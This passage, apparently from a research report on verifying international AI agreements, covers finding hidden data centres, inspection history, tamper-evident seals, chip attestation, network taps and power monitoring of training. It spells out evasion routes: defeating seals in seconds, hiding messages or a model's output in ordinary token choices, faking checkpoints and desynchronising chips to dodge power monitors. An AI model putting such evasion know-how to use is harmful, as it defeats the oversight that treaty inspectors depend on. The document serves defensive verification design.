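The 10,000-chip site could fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers next to such a small building would stand out in a satellite image. The main evidence for the 10 MW limit is a test of Joshua Clymer's image-recognition software, which found every data centre above that size in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and Thiergart are less hopeful, and expect searching for secret data centres to be useful mainly if the sites that matter have more than 50,000 chips.

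Either limit is far above the thresholds in some proposed rules. One draft treaty would require monitoring any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which is 1/625 the size of the smallest site that satellites can reliably find.

Electricity records are also an unreliable way to identify data centres. A data centre draws power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, and the United States alone has 137 known large mining sites. A state could also generate its own power or put the chips inside a power station. The records are stored on a utility's computers, so if cyber offense dominates, a foreign agency could probably steal them, but the host could also falsify them in advance. Satellite images at least come from equipment that the host does not own.

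Inspectors can use purchase and shipping records to estimate an upper limit on the number of hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave about a million chips unaccounted for. A million H100s could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, but they would need about 1.5 gigawatts, which would be very hard to hide in one place. The chips would be much harder to find if they were spread over many places.

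All these estimates assume that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the upper end would be difficult. Teague and colleagues studied an extreme version, 100,000 H100s on the seabed. They estimated how much the chips would warm the passing water:

temperature rise = P / (c × v × w × d).

P is the heat released, c is the heat needed to warm a cubic metre of seawater by one degree (about four million joules), v is the speed of the current, w is the width of the site and d is the depth over which the water mixes. If a site 100 metres wide releases 200 MW of heat and the water mixes to a depth of 10 metres, a current of only 0.17 metres per second keeps the rise to 0.3°C, which is within natural variation, so thermal satellites would probably miss it. Underwater microphones within 5 to 20 kilometres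 might pick up transformer hum, but ships and wind farms produce the same frequencies.

The seabed is a poor place to hide chips. Technicians could not easily reach them to fix the frequent faults, and only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, so other governments could track those ships during construction. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheat would do better to use a mine or an ordinary industrial building.

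Small buildings are the most worrying case. If a state split a future training run across 23 buildings with 100 chips each, every building would fall in the bottom row of the table. Inspectors would probably learn of them only from gaps in the chip records or from someone who worked there.

### Why states refuse inspections they could pass

More inspections would solve some of these problems, but governments have often refused them. In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors.

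In talks on a nuclear test ban, American negotiators asked for 20 on-site inspections a year in 1960 and had come down to seven by February 1963, according to TIME. The Soviet Union offered two or three. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, thought any more would amount to spying. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, offered to accept reasonable security measures while inspectors travelled, and conceded that a tremor near a secret defense site would be "a real problem". In July Khrushchev withdrew even the offer of two or three. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that the treaty the two sides then signed did not cover underground tests, so inspections were no longer needed.

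Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. Simple arithmetic supports this. If one of 100 unexplained tremors in a year were a secret test, three random inspections would have a 3% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 7% chance. Neither would deter much unless seismologists first narrowed the list. Designers of AI inspections should probably worry as much about how inspectors choose sites as about the annual quota.

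Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, offer a general explanation for such failures. They argue that a state can always prove its honesty by letting inspectors see more, so fear of cheating alone does not prevent a deal. But inspectors also learn things that would help their own side in a war. An agreement therefore needs enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, no agreement is possible.

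Their model gives a formula for the minimum. Leaving out a discount for future gains, cheating does not pay if

[s + d(1 − s)] × R ≥ sG − k.

Here s is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that inspectors detect one that has not yet succeeded. R is the largest reward the other side can offer for complying, which the cheat loses if exposed. G is the gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. With R = 30, G = 100 and k = 2, inspectors must detect at least 50% of attempts to deter a programme with a 20% chance of success. If the chance of success rises to 30%, they must detect more than 90%. A technology that lets a cheat succeed quickly therefore needs much closer inspection, which makes AI agreements harder to enforce.

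Iraq continued to obstruct inspectors even though it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. Many of the disputes concerned Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that protected him. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam had good reason to worry, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

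In the INF negotiations, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive plants, so the final treaty allowed narrower inspections. At the Soviet missile factory, a sensor at the exit showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

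AI may be a harder case than missiles. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compared 24 military technologies and found that agreements rarely emerge for those that look like their civilian versions and are also used throughout the economy, a combination they call a "dead zone". AI chips seem to belong there, because a company's data centre may hold bank records, military files and a frontier model in neighbouring racks. Large clusters are a partial exception. Between the world wars, governments managed to limit battleships, which took years to build in shipyards that spies could watch, but not aircraft, which civilian factories could produce. A 100-megawatt data centre would also be hard to build in secret, though a container with 100 chips would not.

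### What changes when hacking is easy?

Offense dominance raises the minimum level of monitoring, because inspectors who cannot trust logs sent over a network need more physical access to get the same assurance. It also makes that access more dangerous to grant. A floor plan could show an attacker where a laboratory keeps its model weights, a list of equipment could show which known flaws to try, and a map of the cooling system would help a saboteur.

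A rival that can hack the site's builders and suppliers may already have the floor plan, in which case an inspection reveals less than the host fears. This applies least to the best-protected laboratories. If they disconnect their networks from the outside world, as the draft SL5 standard requires, a visitor carrying an electronic device is one of the few remaining ways in. Inspectors at such a site might have to work with paper, simple tools and equipment that both sides have examined.

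The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has detailed rules for protecting secrets during an inspection. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member state, with as little as 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country. The host then has up to 108 hours to let the team into the site, though inspectors can watch the exits in the meantime. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if both sides agree. Under "managed access", the host may cover sensitive equipment, remove papers, log off computers and ask inspectors to choose a sample of buildings instead of seeing them all. It must also make a reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it has covered is unrelated to the suspected violation.

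Managed access works well for counting chips because inspectors do not need to see a screen or a file. The host could easily delete software during a 108-hour delay, but it would find it much harder to move 160 tonnes of servers past people watching the exits. The weakness has been political, since no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a government that accuses another and finds nothing embarrasses itself. An AI agreement could avoid this by requiring a few inspections every year at randomly chosen sites, so that a visit would not imply an accusation.

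States could also move their chips to a few agreed sites. Scher and Thiergart note that companies could still own the chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would have fewer buildings to visit, and governments could keep military and intelligence work out of those buildings. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran relied on a similar separation, closely monitoring reactors and centrifuge plants but not military bases. But a saboteur would need to hit fewer sites, and each government would need to believe that the others had moved nearly all their chips too.

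The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* suggests that rival states jointly build and guard neutral data centres for the most sensitive checks. A neutral inspectorate could tell each side only whether the other was complying. Iraq's experience shows why a state might not trust such a body, and if hacking is easy, a single break-in could also expose every member's site plans. The inspectorate should therefore collect as little as possible. Inspectors could leave the floor plans in a safe at each site and take away only the serial numbers and the count.

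## Can evidence of tampering replace protection against it?

Inspectors can check serial numbers and seals to confirm that a chip is where it should be, but these checks don't show what it is computing. The chip could report its own computations if its owner couldn't interfere with the report, and many treaty proposals assume that engineers can build such a chip. A less ambitious goal is to accept that owners can interfere but ensure that interference leaves a trace.

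*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three goals. Tamper-proof hardware stops every relevant attacker. Tamper-evident hardware lets an inspector quickly and cheaply detect an attack afterwards, but does not stop it. Tamper-respondent hardware reacts to an attack, for example by erasing its keys when someone opens the case.

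### What tamper-proof chips were meant to do

Attestation begins when a chip starts up. As each layer of software loads, the hardware adds a short digital fingerprint of it to a running record. The chip signs the record with a private key, and a certificate from the manufacturer confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip. The signed report includes a fresh random number from the inspector, so the owner cannot reuse an old report. If the fingerprints match software that the inspector has already examined, the inspector knows what the chip loaded.

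Confidential computing adds secrecy by having the processor encrypt data before sending them to memory, so a data centre can run a customer's program without being able to read it. Engineers call the protected area a trusted execution environment, or TEE. Gloria Z notes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026) that companies including Apple and Google already design private AI services this way, so commercial demand could pay for much of what a treaty would need.

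An operating license would let a chip do a fixed amount of work. A meter on the chip would count something like clock cycles, and when the allowance ran out, the chip would slow down or stop until its owner got a new license. In a RAND scheme that Ansari describes, an unlicensed chip would fall to 1% of its normal performance. A regulator could switch off chips remotely by withholding licenses. Another design puts thousands of off-switches across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand of them would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors, though Ansari doubts that such small circuits leave enough room for defenses against physical attack.

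All of this works only if the chip contains something its owner cannot read or change. Anyone who copies an attestation key can sign convincing reports without using the chip. Confidential computing fails if the owner can read the encryption keys. A chip can check that a licence is genuine without holding a secret, but it needs a meter that the owner cannot reset, and a private key if it must also report its usage or location. Under a treaty, the owner may be the attacker and can keep the chip in a laboratory for months. People with physical access have already defeated commercial versions of these protections.

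The manufacturer is another weak point. Its certificates are used to authenticate every chip, so hackers who stole its signing keys could create valid reports from chips that do not exist. Even an accurate report may be incomplete, because it typically covers one virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares the hardware with others). Gloria Z points out that the operator could run a second one without reporting it. If a data centre has 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, diverting 1% of that capacity would yield 10²⁴ FLOP in under four months.

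### How tamper evidence works

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. For more than forty years, its inspectors have sealed containers with a loop of wire whose ends lock inside a numbered metal cap. Each cap has unique markings, which the inspectors record before using it. On a later visit, they replace the cap and take the old one back to headquarters to compare it with the record. A newer seal, made of aluminium and polycarbonate, has unique patterns etched into its surfaces, and the IAEA says inspectors can check it on site.

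These seals contain no secret. The host can study one for as long as it likes, but to defeat it, the host still has to open it without visible damage or make a copy with the same random marks. Some fibre-optic seals work similarly. Inspectors photograph the end of a bundle of fibres when they install it and again when they return, and the two photographs differ if someone has cut or replaced the bundle.

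A whole enclosure can also act as a seal. Engineers can embed a fine conducting mesh in its walls and measure the mesh's electrical properties, which change if someone cuts through it. They can also fill the enclosure with radio waves and watch for changes in the reflections. A third design, called a "physical unclonable function", generates a secret key from tiny random variations in the enclosure. Damage to the enclosure changes these variations, so the chip can no longer generate the key or decrypt anything encrypted with it. This protection works without a battery, but the key must be present in the electronics whenever the chip uses it.

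Inspectors can add cameras and take apart a random sample of chips. Sampling works as it does for empty servers, except that inspectors destroy every chip they check. If chips cost $30,000 each, a sample with a 95% chance of including an altered chip costs $9 million if the owner has altered 1% of them, and $90 million if it has altered 0.1%.

| Method | Secret it needs | What a forger could change |
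|---|---|---|
| Seal with random marks or fibres | None | The reference image |
| Mesh or radio sensor | A signing key, if it reports over a network | The baseline measurement |
| Enclosure that generates a key | That key | The list of genuine devices |
| Camera | None if inspectors collect the footage themselves | The footage |
| Taking chips apart | None | The design used for comparison |

The right-hand column matters most if hacking is easy. A state that has replaced a seal could break into the inspectors' database and substitute a picture of the new one, which would then pass inspection. The pictures have to be accurate, but they don't have to be secret as long as nobody can reproduce the marks. Each side can therefore keep its own set, on paper if necessary, with a third in a safe that neither controls, so that a hacker would have to change all three.

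The device that reads the seal also needs protection. According to Nuclear Engineering International, inspectors check the IAEA's new seal with a special lens and customised software. A hacker who altered that software could make it accept any seal. Inspectors should therefore test the device on a few seals that ought to fail, and look at each seal themselves.

### Is evidence enough for a treaty?

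Ansari thinks evidence of tampering is the right standard. Ansari's 2026 taxonomy covers 20 hardware mechanisms (seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement) and rates how close each is to use. Physical inspection is ready now. Chip meters, off-switches and attestation that could withstand a hostile state still need research, and a system requiring several governments to approve each training run cryptographically is speculative. Most of the mechanisms a treaty would need are therefore among the least developed. The ratings are one researcher's reading of the published literature, so secret government work could be further ahead.

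Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers:

- **Commercial actors** want to avoid reporting or licensing costs. They mostly look for weaknesses in software.
- **Well-resourced non-state groups** in permissive countries can also attack selected chips physically.
- **States** have specialised laboratories that can alter a chip's circuits or work out its whole design.

For the first two tiers, protection is enough if breaking it costs more than obeying the rule. Ansari doubts that any chip can keep a state out, and requires only that the attack leave evidence for inspectors to find. The IAEA similarly cannot stop a government from opening a container on its own territory, so it relies on material accounts, inspections and surveillance to detect when one does.

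New chip features would take years to become widespread. Ansari uses an earlier estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by about four years for the new chips to spread. If chipmakers started now, the features would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Governments can require them only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari suggests that this leverage could erode by about 2032 on a pessimistic view or 2036 on an optimistic one. Inspectors can, by contrast, add seals and cameras to chips already in use.

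### The FlexHEG design

The most detailed proposal for combining evidence with on-chip checks is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a small "guarantee processor" that checks the AI chip's activity against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure that protects both the processor and the chip from tampering. The guarantee processor can sign a certificate that the chip's work followed the rules, without revealing the model or the data.

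In the proposal's preferred version, the guarantee processor sits on the data path into and out of the AI chip. It can detect which chips are exchanging data, and it encrypts what leaves the enclosure so that nobody can change it on the way. Encrypting traffic to the wider network would take an estimated 0.5% or so of an H100's computing capacity, and covering the faster links between neighbouring chips would take about 3%. A set number of governments would have to sign any change to the rules.

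Petrie and Aarne argue that the type of enclosure a chip needs depends on how a state might cheat. If the state wants to hide its violations, a tamper-evident enclosure is enough to check what its chips have done. If the state might break the agreement openly, the enclosure has to destroy or permanently disable the chip before anyone can remove the controls. This second type is riskier for the chip's owner, because a false alarm could ruin a working chip and a hidden flaw could let a rival disable thousands at once. An enclosure that only records tampering has no destruct mechanism for a hacker to trigger.

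Heat and repairs make both versions difficult. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so the enclosure has to let air or liquid through without letting tools in. Chips also break down. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions in its Llama 3 training run to hardware, or roughly one fault a year for every seven chips. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 chips would have about ten a year. Many faults need no repair, and the rack could contain spare chips, but engineers who often have to open an enclosure get many chances to tamper with it.

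Petrie and Aarne wanted the system to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. A prototype that measures a chip's power use exists, but when Ansari reviewed the field in April 2026, nobody had built the full design or tested it against physical attack. The enclosure could come first, as Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing tamper-evidence methods to AI chips would take two to ten person-years.

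### How easily can someone defeat a seal?

The published tests are discouraging. *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) reports that a team at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, closely examined 244 seal designs and found a way to remove every one and put back the original or a counterfeit without detection. On average, one practised person with simple tools needed 1.4 minutes per seal, and half the seals took 43 seconds or less. The median cost of tools and supplies was $5. Forty-six of the designs were in use for nuclear safeguards. Expensive seals were hardly better, since each extra dollar in price added an average of 0.3 seconds to the attack.

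The team did not test most of these attacks on real inspectors. According to *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006), rigorous blind tests confirmed 7% of the 393 attacks and informal tests confirmed another 7%. For 52%, the seals' users agreed after a demonstration or briefing that the attack would work, and for the remaining 34% the team relied on its own judgment. The results also predate the IAEA's newer seal.

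However, inspectors may do no better than the team assumed. At a conference on seals, 72 tamper-detection specialists did no better than chance at picking out food and drug packages that a student had tampered with. The packaging was cheap, but the specialists knew that someone had tampered with some of it. Johnston also found that inspectors with electronic readers tended to trust the reading even when the seal had obvious physical damage.

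Better procedures would help, because about 60% of the attacks have simple, inexpensive countermeasures, such as giving inspectors a genuine seal to compare with the one they are checking. But if the seals on a data centre's 6,250 servers were as weak as those in the study, one person could defeat them all in about 146 hours, or less than four working weeks. Seals would therefore do little to limit large-scale tampering without cameras watching the servers and further protection around the chips.

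Johnston argues that ordinary seals have a basic flaw, because they have to preserve the signs of a break-in until someone looks, which gives an intruder time to hide them. "Anti-evidence" seals instead store a secret number that the inspectors know, and erase it as soon as someone opens the container. If the number is four bytes long, an intruder has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of guessing it. This makes the seal much harder to counterfeit, but a hacker who stole the inspectors' list of numbers could program a fake seal to give the right one. Inspectors could add a metal seal, so that a cheat would also have to reproduce its pattern of scratches.

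### Flaws built in at the factory

A seal can reveal only changes made after inspectors first recorded the seal. If someone weakened the chip, the enclosure or the seal itself during manufacture, the flaw was there before the reference image was taken, so comparing the seal with that image later will not reveal it.

Ansari considers this the most serious threat from states, because one change to a design or a production line can affect every chip that follows. Petrie and Aarne add that the states under inspection may help design and make the monitoring hardware. Such a state could propose an enclosure with a subtle weakness that only its own laboratories know how to exploit. If cyber offense dominates, a state might not need to take part in the design, since it could break into the designer's network and alter the files.

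Destructively examining a random sample of chips helps if only some are bad. If all of them have the same flaw, detection depends on whether the examiner can recognise it, and examining more than one chip hardly helps. O'Gara and colleagues point out that greater chip complexity makes it harder for attackers to find the security circuits, but also harder for defenders to find malicious ones.

This is a good reason to put the checks in a small, separate guarantee processor. Its designers could publish the whole design, and each government could scan randomly chosen copies to see whether they match it. Petrie and Aarne also suggest buying processors from three manufacturers, running the same program on all of them and accepting the answer that at least two give, so that one corrupt factory could not change the result alone. Neither precaution would catch a mistake everyone had overlooked in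 the published design, and an AI model good at finding flaws could help whichever side used it on the design first.

### When the evidence comes too late

Inspectors see a broken seal only when they next check it. If a state opens its enclosures the day after a visit and nobody returns for 90 days, it could finish a three-month training run and have the weights before anyone notices.

The delay matters even more for secrets, because a thief may need to compromise only one chip to copy a model's weights. Tamper evidence therefore suits rules about how a state uses thousands of chips over several months, but it is a poor way to protect the weights.

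Enclosures could provide evidence sooner by regularly signaling that all is well, and inspectors could investigate any enclosure whose signal stops. But a hacker could fake a simple signal, so each enclosure would need a secret key to sign its messages. Inspectors would then again rely on the kind of secret that tamper evidence was supposed to avoid, although someone who stole a key could fool them only until they next examined the enclosure in person.

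### Do attacks on chips scale?

The main argument for imperfect hardware is that a large training run needs thousands of chips. Ansari argues that altering or probing that many individually would be economically implausible even for a state. If each chip has its own key, extracting one key compromises only that chip.

O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres, so people have already modified this kind of hardware on an industrial scale. Protective enclosures, which those cards lacked, would slow this work. Petrie and Aarne think a state could set up a systematic process for disabling the controls on many chips, but say the cost per chip is hard to estimate. Software flaws are a bigger worry, because an attacker who finds one in the guarantee processor may be able to use it on every chip without opening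 any enclosures.

The protection also weakens as training becomes more efficient. A state laboratory that could alter ten chips a day would need nearly three years to alter 10,000, but less than five months to alter 1,400. In three years' time, 1,400 chips could be enough to match what a 10²⁶ FLOP training run achieves today. If they were among 50,000 chips in a data centre, each in its own enclosure, inspectors who examined 110 enclosures at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one that the state had opened. They would still have to recognise the signs of tampering, which the 72 specialists at the seals conference could not do.

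## Can rivals check what chips are doing without trusting each other's devices?

A seal cannot show whether the processor inside was already compromised when it was sealed. In a working draft, Cankaya therefore gives up on finding a chip that both sides trust. He cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the impurities in its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rivals could share, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

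Cankaya would instead monitor the cables that connect AI chips to the outside world, without trusting the chips themselves. The draft describes a design that has not yet been tested experimentally, and Cankaya asks specialists to point out its mistakes.

### From the cable to the verdict

Suppose a customer asks a model in a monitored data centre to summarise a contract. The request arrives and the summary leaves through optical fibre, mixed with other customers' traffic, file transfers and maintenance work. A passive splitter copies all of this traffic. The simplest kind consists of two strands of glass fused so that some of the light crosses from one to the other.

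The copy goes to a network tap, a device the verifier trusts. The tap computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of each group of packets, the small chunks that networks divide data into. Changing one letter of the summary would change the hash completely, and nobody can reconstruct the contract from the hash. The tap doesn't identify contracts or any other kind of file. Its circuits are fixed and run no software, so an intruder has very little to attack.

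The verifier's tap sends only hashes of the traffic out of the building. A second splitter gives the prover a copy of these hashes, and the prover compares them with hashes that its own device computes from its own copy of the traffic. The two sets would differ if the tap had added part of the contract to its message. Each side records when the hashes arrive, because a tap that sent timestamps could hide information in their last few digits. The prover stores the original traffic and a manifest listing which job each stretch of hashes supposedly belongs to.

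Weeks later, the verifier picks a few thousand hashes at random, including the one covering the contract. The prover must supply the matching traffic to a sealed evaluation room inside the same data centre. The room contains at least three computers from different supply chains: one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. Each computer checks that the traffic produces the recorded hash, reruns the declared model on the contract to check that it gets the same summary, and then applies the agreement's rules, for example by checking that the model is on an approved list.

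The computers release a verdict only if they agree. If they find no violation, the verdict may contain only the hashes they checked, so the verifier never learns that the data included a contract. If the job broke a rule, the verdict would point to the suspicious hashes. A prover that cannot produce matching traffic fails at once. If the recomputed summary differs, or the computers disagree, the two sides have to investigate, because the cause could be cheating or a technical fault.

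### Why both sides can accept the shared parts

Each government relies on its own processors. The parts both must trust are analog: the splitters, one-way links and walls around the equipment. Either side can examine a splitter under a microscope, or remove one at short notice and take it to a laboratory. It only has to confirm that the part contains no electronics, which is much easier than showing that billions of transistors do nothing unexpected.

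A one-way fibre link carries the verifier's choice of samples into the evaluation room. It has a laser only at the verifier's end and a light detector only at the room's end. The prover also uses splitters to check the fibre for light travelling out of the room. A hacked computer in the room therefore can't send model weights out through this link.

The outgoing cable needs different protection, because the verifier's device could send correct hashes while hiding secrets in tiny changes to the light's wavelength or timing. The prover therefore adds its own repeater, which turns the light into an electrical signal and sends the same bits onward as fresh light, at times the prover chooses. This removes the hidden changes, but the prover's repeater could alter the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of the repeater's output to the verifier's device, which compares it with what it sent.

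The prover may also try to smuggle out the results of forbidden work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway designed to make this harder. A prover could hide a message in the freely chosen numbers in each packet's header, so the gateway overwrites them with random ones. Whoever chose the random numbers could also hide a message in them, so each side's device commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. The result is random as long as at least one side chose randomly.

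### What the design takes for granted

| Assumption | What a cheat could do if it were false |
|---|---|
| Guards and sensors control the premises | Carry out a drive, or send data by radio or through a power cable |
| Inspectors installed every part correctly | Run a fibre around the tap |
| The list of data centres is complete | Do the forbidden work somewhere else |
| Nobody can find two files with the same hash | Run a forbidden job and later present an innocent one |
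| The computers in the evaluation room do not share a flaw | Fool all of them with one attack |

The hash assumption is probably the easiest to protect. After the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026, a cautious designer could have each tap compute two unrelated hashes, so that a forger would have to find two different files that match under both.

Controlling the premises is harder. Cankaya thinks hidden radio, sound and power-line signals can realistically be held below a few thousand bits per second, but not eliminated. At 1,000 bits per second, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. But a token of text needs only about 17 bits, so the same signal could carry nearly 60 tokens a second, enough for the output of one AI agent. A leak that hardly affects a ban on moving models could therefore seriously weaken a ban on using a model to design a weapon.

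### Messages hidden in ordinary answers

The gateway cannot overwrite the model's answers, because customers need them. A model usually chooses each token partly at random, and a cheat could steer those choices to encode a secret message. Recomputation removes most of this freedom, but some remains if the evaluation room allows small differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token remain. In their worst case, 200,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens per second, so the hidden channel carries 40 million bits per second and could leak a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

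Fifty thousand chips producing 250 tokens a second each would have a much smaller channel, of 1.25 million bits per second. Removing the same model through it would take 74 days. However, the channel could carry about 74,000 tokens of hidden text every second, so a state could run a forbidden model on nearly 300 of those chips and send out all of its output hidden inside innocent answers.

The small differences that make this possible come from rounding. Chips keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. If a chip kept three digits, adding 4 to 1,000 would give 1,000, and adding another 4 would still give 1,000. Adding the two fours first would give 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. AI chips may add numbers in a different order when they process a different number of requests together.

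To fix this, Cankaya proposes that the prover record that number, along with the chip type, the software, the exact weights and how the work was divided between chips. The evaluation room can then repeat the arithmetic to the last bit, even on different hardware. Cankaya has built an emulator that does this for a four-billion-parameter model, but has not yet optimised it for speed. Cankaya and colleagues also point to software released by DeepSeek that gives identical results however many requests the chips handle together, reportedly with little loss of performance. If this works at scale, any difference could be treated as a fault or a false declaration, and the hidden channel would almost disappear.

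Other channels are much smaller. Because chips sometimes break, a cheat could disguise a deliberate stop in an answer as a failure and encode a message in its timing. At normal failure rates, 200,000 chips could send only about 1,000 bits a day this way.

### Accounting for every hour of chip time

A state could also train a forbidden model and leave it in the building until the state was ready to abandon the agreement. Taps on the outside cables might record nothing unusual. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their gateway does not directly prevent secret work and only makes the results hard to remove. The verifier therefore also needs to know whether the declared jobs account for everything the chips did.

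*Verifying International Agreements on AI* compares two ways to check what chips are doing without relying on the chips' own reports. Its researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts and looked on paper for ways to defeat each method, but did not build anything.

One option is to tap the links inside the data centre. Individual chips exchange data at around a terabyte a second over proprietary connections, and tapping these would require engineers to redesign some of the data centre's most advanced equipment. Links between servers are slower, at roughly 100 gigabytes a second, but would still fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. The taps could keep only random samples, and nobody has yet worked out how to prove from these that the chips ran only the declared program. Taps between servers would also miss data sent between chips in the same server.

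The other option combines power sensors with partial re-running. Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model. The verifier picks some neighbouring pairs at random and repeats the training between them on secure computers. If a run has 1,000 such stretches, repeating 20 takes 2% of the original computation. This checks that the declared training happened as described, and the verifier then has to check that it accounts for all the time the chips were running. One version of the calculation is

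chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation).

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that goes into useful work. Suppose the prover has 10,000 chips running for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and declares a run of 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% utilisation, the declared run accounts for all 7.2 million chip-hours. But if the prover's engineers have secretly reached 50%, the run needs only 5.8 million. The remaining 1.4 million chip-hours could keep 2,000 chips working on something else for the whole month.

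The verifier could assume 50% utilisation to be safe, but an honest prover that achieved 40% could not then account for a fifth of its chip time. Utilisation can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work and the equipment. Power readings help narrow the range, but the energy per operation varies too. Mauricio Baker and colleagues accept that small violations could go undetected within this margin, and they consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months. A margin of 2,000 chips may be tolerable now but will become less so as training gets more efficient.

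A cheat could also fake the checkpoints, for example by hiding a finished model in the training data and writing "training" code that copies it out. The verifier can make this harder by requiring random starting weights and a random data order, then testing whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it supposedly saw last. These checks don't suit some reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own data during training, so nobody can shuffle it beforehand. The study lists code and data designed to fool partial re-running among its unsolved problems.

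Cankaya suggests another check that could expose a model left in the building. The verifier fills the chips' memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces and times the replies. If the memory is full, it has no room for a secret model. Filling the working memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, and filling their drives would take hours. A cheating operator might fetch the requested pieces from another machine, but that should add one or two microseconds to the reply time. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a verifier can measure this delay reliably enough to tell one server's memory from another's.

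### How far have the tests got?

Power sensing has the best experimental support. Kimpson's electrical current probe caught all 188 bursts of hidden training on one chip. Two studies from earlier in 2026 used labelled examples of training. Gargiulo and Kulp identified training with 97% accuracy on model families that were new to their software. They initially caught only 48–88% of a disguised form of lightweight training, but an additional test raised this to at least 98%. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% accuracy across nine types of chip, but only 43% against a similar disguise. They used the chips' own readings, which a hostile owner could falsify. Kimpson's probe avoids that problem, but Kimpson did not test it against someone who kept adjusting the disguise to evade it.

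An innocent mistake could also disable the monitor. In one test, Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings used to teach the software what permitted work looks like, but included it in the ones used to set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed every hidden burst and raised no alarms. Inspectors could have discovered this by deliberately running ordinary training, because the faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of it. They should run this test routinely, even though it would not expose every deliberate attempt to corrupt the recordings.

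*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) studies a data centre rather than a single chip. Its passive meter can detect training hidden among declared inference, and when the run is long, it catches most cheats within a day. The result applies to synchronous training, in which the chips update the model in step, so a cheat might try to evade detection by making the chips less synchronised. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) addresses how much computation took place, whatever its type, and describes the question as open. A treaty that limits FLOP needs an answer to this question as well as a way to recognise training.

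The network gateway is further from use. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software at 39 million bits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Some of the parts already work at full speed. Another team has built a device that removes hidden messages from packet headers at 100 billion bits per second, though its operator has to trust it. Stock exchanges also use network taps to keep records for regulators, and Deutsche Börse has used 60 of them in Frankfurt. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. Specialists then need to make a serious attempt to break the complete design.

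### What would it cost?

Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and preferably less than 1%. Storage should fit easily within that budget. When a service sends an answer one token at a time, each token travels in about 200 bytes of packaging. If 50,000 chips each produced 250 tokens a second, they would send out about 19,000 terabytes in 90 days. If incoming traffic were just as large and storage cost $30 a terabyte, keeping all of it would cost about $1.2 million, compared with $1.5 billion for the chips alone.

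Sensors could cost much more if the verifier wanted one on every chip, because states would have to make and install millions. One per rack would be cheaper but less precise. Guards are a continuing expense, and they would cost small data centres the most per chip, since a building with 100 chips might need nearly as many guards as one with 10,000. Cankaya's percentage therefore looks plausible for large sites but much less so for small ones.

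### One neutral data centre or many sealed rooms?

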